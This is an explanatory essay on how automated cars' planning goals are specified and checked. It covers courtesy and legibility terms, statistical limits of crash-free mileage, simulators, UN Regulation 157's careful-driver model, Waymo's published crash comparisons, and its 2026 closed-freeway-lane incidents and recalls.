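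The reward function has to specify how much other people's losses count. Suppose merging now saves the automated car's passenger six seconds but delays the hatchback and the eight cars behind it by one second each. A planner that scores only its own progress will merge. A planner that counts each second lost by someone else as λ seconds of its passenger's time will merge only if 6 is greater than 9λ, which means λ must be below two thirds. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) uses an adjustable weight like this to set how selfish the automated car is towards the driver it merges with.

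*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a term for courtesy, which measures how much the automated car's behaviour makes another driver worse off. The paper finds that a similar term helps to explain how people drive in the NGSIM recordings, which suggests that human drivers don't only pursue their own progress. It argues that automated cars should perhaps be more courteous than people are now.

An increase has to be measured from some starting point, and the choice of starting point can change whether a car counts as discourteous. The car that pressed up behind a slower driver in the left lane made her worse off than she would have been without it, because she had to move over. But compared with a road where everyone used the overtaking lane only to overtake, it only made her do what she should have done already. The first comparison makes almost every merge discourteous, while the second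 lets a car put a good deal of pressure on others and justify it by the rules.

Adding up lost seconds also doesn't account for how the car gets other drivers to give way. The hatchback's driver may lose one second because she saw an indicator and chose to make room, or because a car lurched towards her and she braked in alarm. The delay is the same, but most people would object only to the lurch. The designers could add a penalty for alarming people, but they may prefer a constraint that forbids the car from gaining anything by making someone fear a crash.

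A possible rule is that a manoeuvre must still work when the other driver knows what the car will do next. Using an indicator passes this test because it works by informing the other driver. A nudge from a car that always retreats fails because it depends on the driver falsely believing that the car might keep going. But straddling two lanes to push a driver into a third also passes, since the driver can know the plan and still have nowhere else to go. The rule would therefore need a second part, such as a ban on taking away space or priority that the other driver is entitled to. The rule would make the car slower in dense traffic, where it would have to rely on other drivers to let it in.

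### Movements that people can read

An automated car can influence people honestly by making its intentions easy to recognise. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out.

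Legibility applies Bayes' rule in the opposite direction, with a person inferring what the car intends. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb thinks an approaching car is as likely to stop as not. If it brakes late and gently, she may notice only a slight slowing. With the same figures as for the oncoming driver, that raises her estimate of the probability that it will stop to 0.78, and she waits. If the car brakes early and firmly, as 60% of stopping cars do and only 3% of the others, the odds rise by a factor of 20 and her estimate rises to 0.95. She can then set off sooner, so the car may recover some of the time it lost by braking early.

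To produce such motion, engineers can add a term to the planner's score for the probability that an observer would assign to the car's true intention. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016 instead assumes that the human driver already knows the path the car has chosen for the next moments, so the car doesn't need to signal it. Backing up at a junction works in that model because it gives her more room. A real driver would probably also take it as a sign that the car was letting her go first. Both effects encourage her to go in this case, but a planner that doesn't model what observers infer can't detect when its movements mislead them.

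The term depends on a model of the observer, which, like any model of people, can be wrong. It can also conflict with comfort, since passengers may dislike the early, firm braking that helps the pedestrian. Several people may also interpret the same movement differently. If a car slows early for a pedestrian at the kerb, the driver behind may think it is about to park, and may pull out to overtake just as the pedestrian steps into the road.

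Legibility can require the car to give up some flexibility. The car can stay well back from the van to show the oncoming driver that it will wait, or stop at the edge of the lane with its indicator on to show that it will go when there is room. A planner that gives weight to keeping options open will tend to stop the car somewhere in between. The oncoming driver then can't tell what the car will do, and if he slows down while he works it out, the car may treat this as a sign that he is yielding.

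## Checking whether the car meets the specification

An examiner can count the miles an automated car drives without crashing, run its software in a simulator, test the car in a list of situations, compare it with a model of a careful driver, or study its makers' written argument that it is safe. Each method reveals different faults, so a car can do well on one and badly on another.

### Miles without a crash

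Counting crashes requires no theory of good driving, but the worst crashes are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a short lemma. If a car has probability p of crashing in any hour, independently of earlier hours, the probability that it completes m hours without a crash is (1 − p)^m. When m = 1/p and p is below 0.1, this is at least e^(−2), or about 14%. For the tiny values of p that matter on the road, it is about 37%.

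A car that crashes once in a thousand hours on average has a 37% chance of completing a thousand-hour test without a crash. A car that never crashes gets the same result, so distinguishing the two requires a longer test.

| Length of the test | Chance that the flawed car has a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1/p hours | 37% |
| 2/p hours | 14% |
| 3/p hours | 5% |
| 5/p hours | 0.7% |

For human drivers, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a rate of one fatal crash per million hours, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. For automated cars to be a thousand times safer, the rate must be one per billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Checking either rate takes at least that many miles of driving. Limiting the chance of passing a flawed car to 5% takes three times as many, all without a fatal crash. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 30 million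 miles in under eight weeks and 30 billion in about 144 years.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assume that changing a single line of the planning software restarts the count of miles, because the change may have introduced a new failure. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week received new planning software every six weeks, each version would cover only 24 million miles. This assumption is stricter than necessary, because engineers can often show that a change affects only certain situations. But they can be wrong, as Waymo's were when an update to its cars' predictions led the cars to pass stopped school buses. A record spread over many versions is better evidence of how well a company develops software than of how safe the current version is.

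Common crashes are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. That is about one per 250,000 miles, so a few million miles of driving are enough to show whether an automated car crashes more often.

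California requires much less before a company can put automated cars into service. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase. A car with the human crash rate would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without a police-reportable crash. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance, so the mileage requirement can expose only very bad driving.

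The kind of miles matters too, because a company can quickly add miles on empty roads that don't challenge the planner. Counting disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over to prevent a crash, has the same problem. Disengagements happen often enough to count, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that these near misses predict crashes in rare, difficult cases.

### Simulators and test scenarios

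A simulator can simulate billions of miles of driving without endangering anyone, and engineers can test old and new software in exactly the same situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that showing that a simulator is realistic is as hard as showing that the car is safe.

Suppose engineers have confirmed that a simulator predicts the crash rate of one version of a car's software to within one crash per billion hours. They then change the planner, and once in 100 million hours the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, a rate ten times the simulator's margin of error. These crashes never happen in the simulator, because the old version never confused anyone in this way and the engineers had no reason to make the simulated drivers react like that.

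Simulated drivers are also less varied than real ones, as Rahmani and colleagues found. Simulation is therefore better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If the planner makes a clear mistake in a simulator, engineers should fix it even if the simulated traffic is crude. But even a billion simulated miles without a crash are weak evidence that the car is safe if the simulated drivers don't behave like real ones.

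Scenario tests suit a specification because an examiner can write at least one test for every clause, but there are too many possible situations to test them all. If a lane closure can vary in ten respects, such as the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the presence of workers, and each has five possibilities, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations. A thousand tests would cover about one in ten thousand of them. The examiner has to assume that a car that passes these tests would also pass similar ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the arguments for that assumption weak. Makers who know the tests can also tune their software to pass them, so it helps to keep some tests secret.

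### Putting numbers on a careful driver

A car can crash in a test without having driven badly, since a careful person might have crashed too. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, therefore describes a "competent and careful human driver" in numbers. If that driver could have avoided the crash, the system should have avoided it too.

When another car cuts in, the model driver behaves as follows.

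1. The driver notices a risk once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
3. Starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds.
4. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the other car is going 10 m/s slower. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the driver brakes, by 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore avoids a crash if the initial gap was at least 21 metres. An automated system fails this standard if it hits a car that cuts in 25 metres ahead, but not if the car cuts in at 15 metres. Adding a tenth of a second to the driver's reaction time would increase the gap needed by a metre.

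The regulation also has a direct formula for the system. It must avoid the crash if, when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the line, the time to collision is longer than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed, provided that the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. This corresponds to responding in 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The response time is shorter than the human model's partly because the clock starts later, when the other car is already crossing the line.

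A later amendment added a second model driver, which rates danger on a continuous scale and starts braking gently before the situation becomes critical. This driver can avoid some crashes that a purely reactive one can't.

Waymo uses a different model, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It describes a sober driver who never looks away, a higher standard than most people meet. The model measures response time from when another road user's behaviour begins to differ from what an attentive driver would expect, and it responds later if the evidence builds up gradually than if it comes all at once. Waymo's researchers based the timing on how people had responded in real traffic conflicts.

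Waymo said that its car's impact speed in the Santa Monica collision was 6 mph and that an attentive human's would have been 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², the human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds after the car. In 2022, Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. A model of an attentive human driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

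In the reactive UN model and Waymo's model, being "careful" mainly means reacting promptly and braking firmly. Both leave out the choice of approach speed, which was Koopman's objection in the Santa Monica case. They are also of little use for judging a car that drives into a closed lane, because the mistake there is entering the lane at all.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Most published crash rates for driverless cars are Waymo's, because other companies seldom disclose how many miles they drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers in which Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, first over 7.1 million miles and later over 56.7 million. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives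 the results. The IIHS study is the main independent comparison, and ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes its method. Waymo's newest figures, through June 2026, appear in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Done by | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
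| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Waymo | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | Waymo and Swiss Re | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Waymo | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | IIHS | 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's own figures, 2026 | 271 million | Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

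Serious injuries are rare enough for chance to affect the estimate. Kusano and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99% for the 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles, so the true reduction could be much smaller. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are more common, and the estimated reduction for those is 96%, with a narrower interval of 87% to 99%.

On its website, Waymo now reports 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, that is about three such crashes, compared with 57 for human drivers. If the human rate is exactly right, a count of three gives an interval of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction in these crashes.

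Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate. Allowing only for chance, the interval for that reduction is about 60% to 76%, but the choice of which crashes to count may matter more. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside in a car park, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore estimated which of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving, and kept 22% of them. If they had judged twice as many of Waymo's incidents to be reportable, the reduction would have been 37%.

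The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the IIHS cautions that the sample there was small.

Some critics object that the comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi may do better mainly because it has modern automatic braking. In the insurance study, Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims when compared only with the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems. This only partly answers the objection, because drunk and distracted people drive new cars too.

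Other objections concern what the figures leave out. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, argues that dashboards of total results can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, accepts that the cars were safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

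Deaths are still too rare to compare. The United States has recently had about one road death per 80 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have three or four in 271 million miles. Even a recorded death may reveal little about how the car drove. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another driver hit him and fled.

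### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The following spring, its cars began driving into construction zones. Waymo described the early events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) gives dates for several of the later ones.

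| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software of all the affected cars, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June |
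| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 9 November | Three cars drove into coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed a second recall, covering 4,488 cars |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The remedy made them better at recognising construction zones, gave these zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures, and let remote assistants do more if a car entered one anyway.

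The incidents resumed in the autumn. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the three entries on 9 November came three days after Waymo narrowed its operating limits to reduce its cars' exposure to closures.

In April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated cars, adopted new rules to strengthen its oversight and enforcement (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November it declared Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited the Burlingame closure and the car that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, and said both incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective work (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

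Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every state but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy and that keeping the cars off freeways was temporary.

### A good record and a real danger

Waymo's injury record and the DMV's finding can both be right, because the record averages over all of Waymo's driving, and little of that can have been on freeways. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million of the 271 million miles by the end of 2025, when it had offered public freeway rides for less than two months. The DMV didn't judge the whole service unsafe, and it still let the cars use ordinary streets.

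Crash statistics also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. The newspaper report on Phoenix found in NHTSA's data no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction there, but NHTSA's recall file lists six events in April in which Waymo's cars drove into construction zones there.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents of October and November. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of injuring somebody, there would be a 5% chance that none of the eleven would. The evidence is weaker still because cars that entered the same closure together faced similar conditions.

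A rough calculation shows how the cars could meet the standard of fewer crashes than human drivers but fail the standard of no unreasonable risk. Eleven entries in 40 days is about 100 a year. If one in a hundred seriously injured a road worker, there would be one such injury a year. In June, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. The fleet would still prevent far more serious injuries than it caused, but road workers would face a danger that a careful driver would hardly ever create.

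Waymo's June filing counts only the failures. An examiner would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly to work out how often they make this mistake. Thirteen failures in 1,000 closures would be very bad driving, while thirteen in a million might be better than most people manage.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. Its makers start with one large claim, divide it into smaller ones, and support each with evidence. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an unsigned online summary, describes a 2023 paper in which Waymo set out its approach and a way of assessing how credible such a case is.

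For closed lanes, the large claim might be that the cars don't endanger road workers. Waymo's engineers could divide it into smaller claims based on the company's June measures.

| Smaller claim | Evidence an examiner could ask for |
|---|---|
| Waymo learns of planned closures and keeps its cars away | Official closure notices compared with the cars' routes |
| A car recognises a closure that nobody announced | Recordings of many closures, including some the engineers never used |
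| It stays out even when another hazard is near | Simulations that place a hazard beside the cones |
| If it gets in, it slows down and leaves safely | Tests on a closed track |
| Remote assistants can help in time | Response times from real requests |

Like a car's sensors, these protections back one another up only if they fail independently. If workers move a closure at the last minute, it may be missing from the notices and its cones may also be arranged unusually, so the first two protections could fail together.

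The makers should also state in advance what would prove their safety case wrong. They could commit to taking the cars off freeways if they reach a certain number of entries per thousand closures. Without such a limit, the makers can treat each new incident as an isolated exception and carry on.

### Finding out which part failed

When an automated car breaks a rule, an investigator can check five possible causes in order: the rule was missing, the engineers translated it wrongly, another requirement outranked it, the car failed to recognise that it applied, or the car guessed wrongly about what people would do. The investigator can look for the first three in the specification and the code. Finding the last two also requires recordings from the drive.

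Waymo's software probably already had a rule to keep out of construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, which implies that it already treated construction zones as something to avoid. A rule about what to do once inside may have been missing or too weak, since the June update added a reduction in speed. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car had sped up.

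The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's engineers translated the rule wrongly. They had to define "closed" as a pattern the software could detect. Suppose they counted a lane as closed only if cones ran across it. A car could then detect every cone in a line beside the lane and still treat a gap between two of them as an entrance, and better sensors wouldn't correct that mistake.

In its filing, Waymo cites problems with both ranking and recognition. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the closures. For the largest group of events, involving seven cars in the Bay Area, Waymo blamed wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone, without separating the two. The form has a separate field for the cause, but it is blank in both the 2 July filing and NHTSA's copy of the 17 June version.

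A wrong guess about people is the most likely explanation for the attempt to pass the rolling roadblock, where the patrol car's movements made sense only if you knew what the officer was trying to do. For the closed lanes, Waymo's June filing doesn't mention predictions of other people's behaviour, but such predictions may still have played a part. For example, a car might have followed a construction lorry through the cones because its software expected the lorry to continue along an open lane.

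Engineers with the recordings could separate these causes by replaying each drive with one thing changed. If the car stays out once they mark the closure correctly by hand, it had failed to recognise the closure. If it still goes in, they can replay the drive without the nearby hazard. Staying out then would point to the ranking. They can also replace the software's predictions of other vehicles with what those vehicles did. If the car stays out only after that change, the software had predicted another vehicle's movement wrongly. Engineers may need to make more than one change, because the causes can combine.

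The June filing can't explain the incidents in October and November, which happened after its remedy was in place. The remedy may have been incomplete, or the cars may have encountered a new problem. Waymo attributed the later incidents to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times. California will reconsider the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The company could provide that evidence without telling the public which part of the system had failed.
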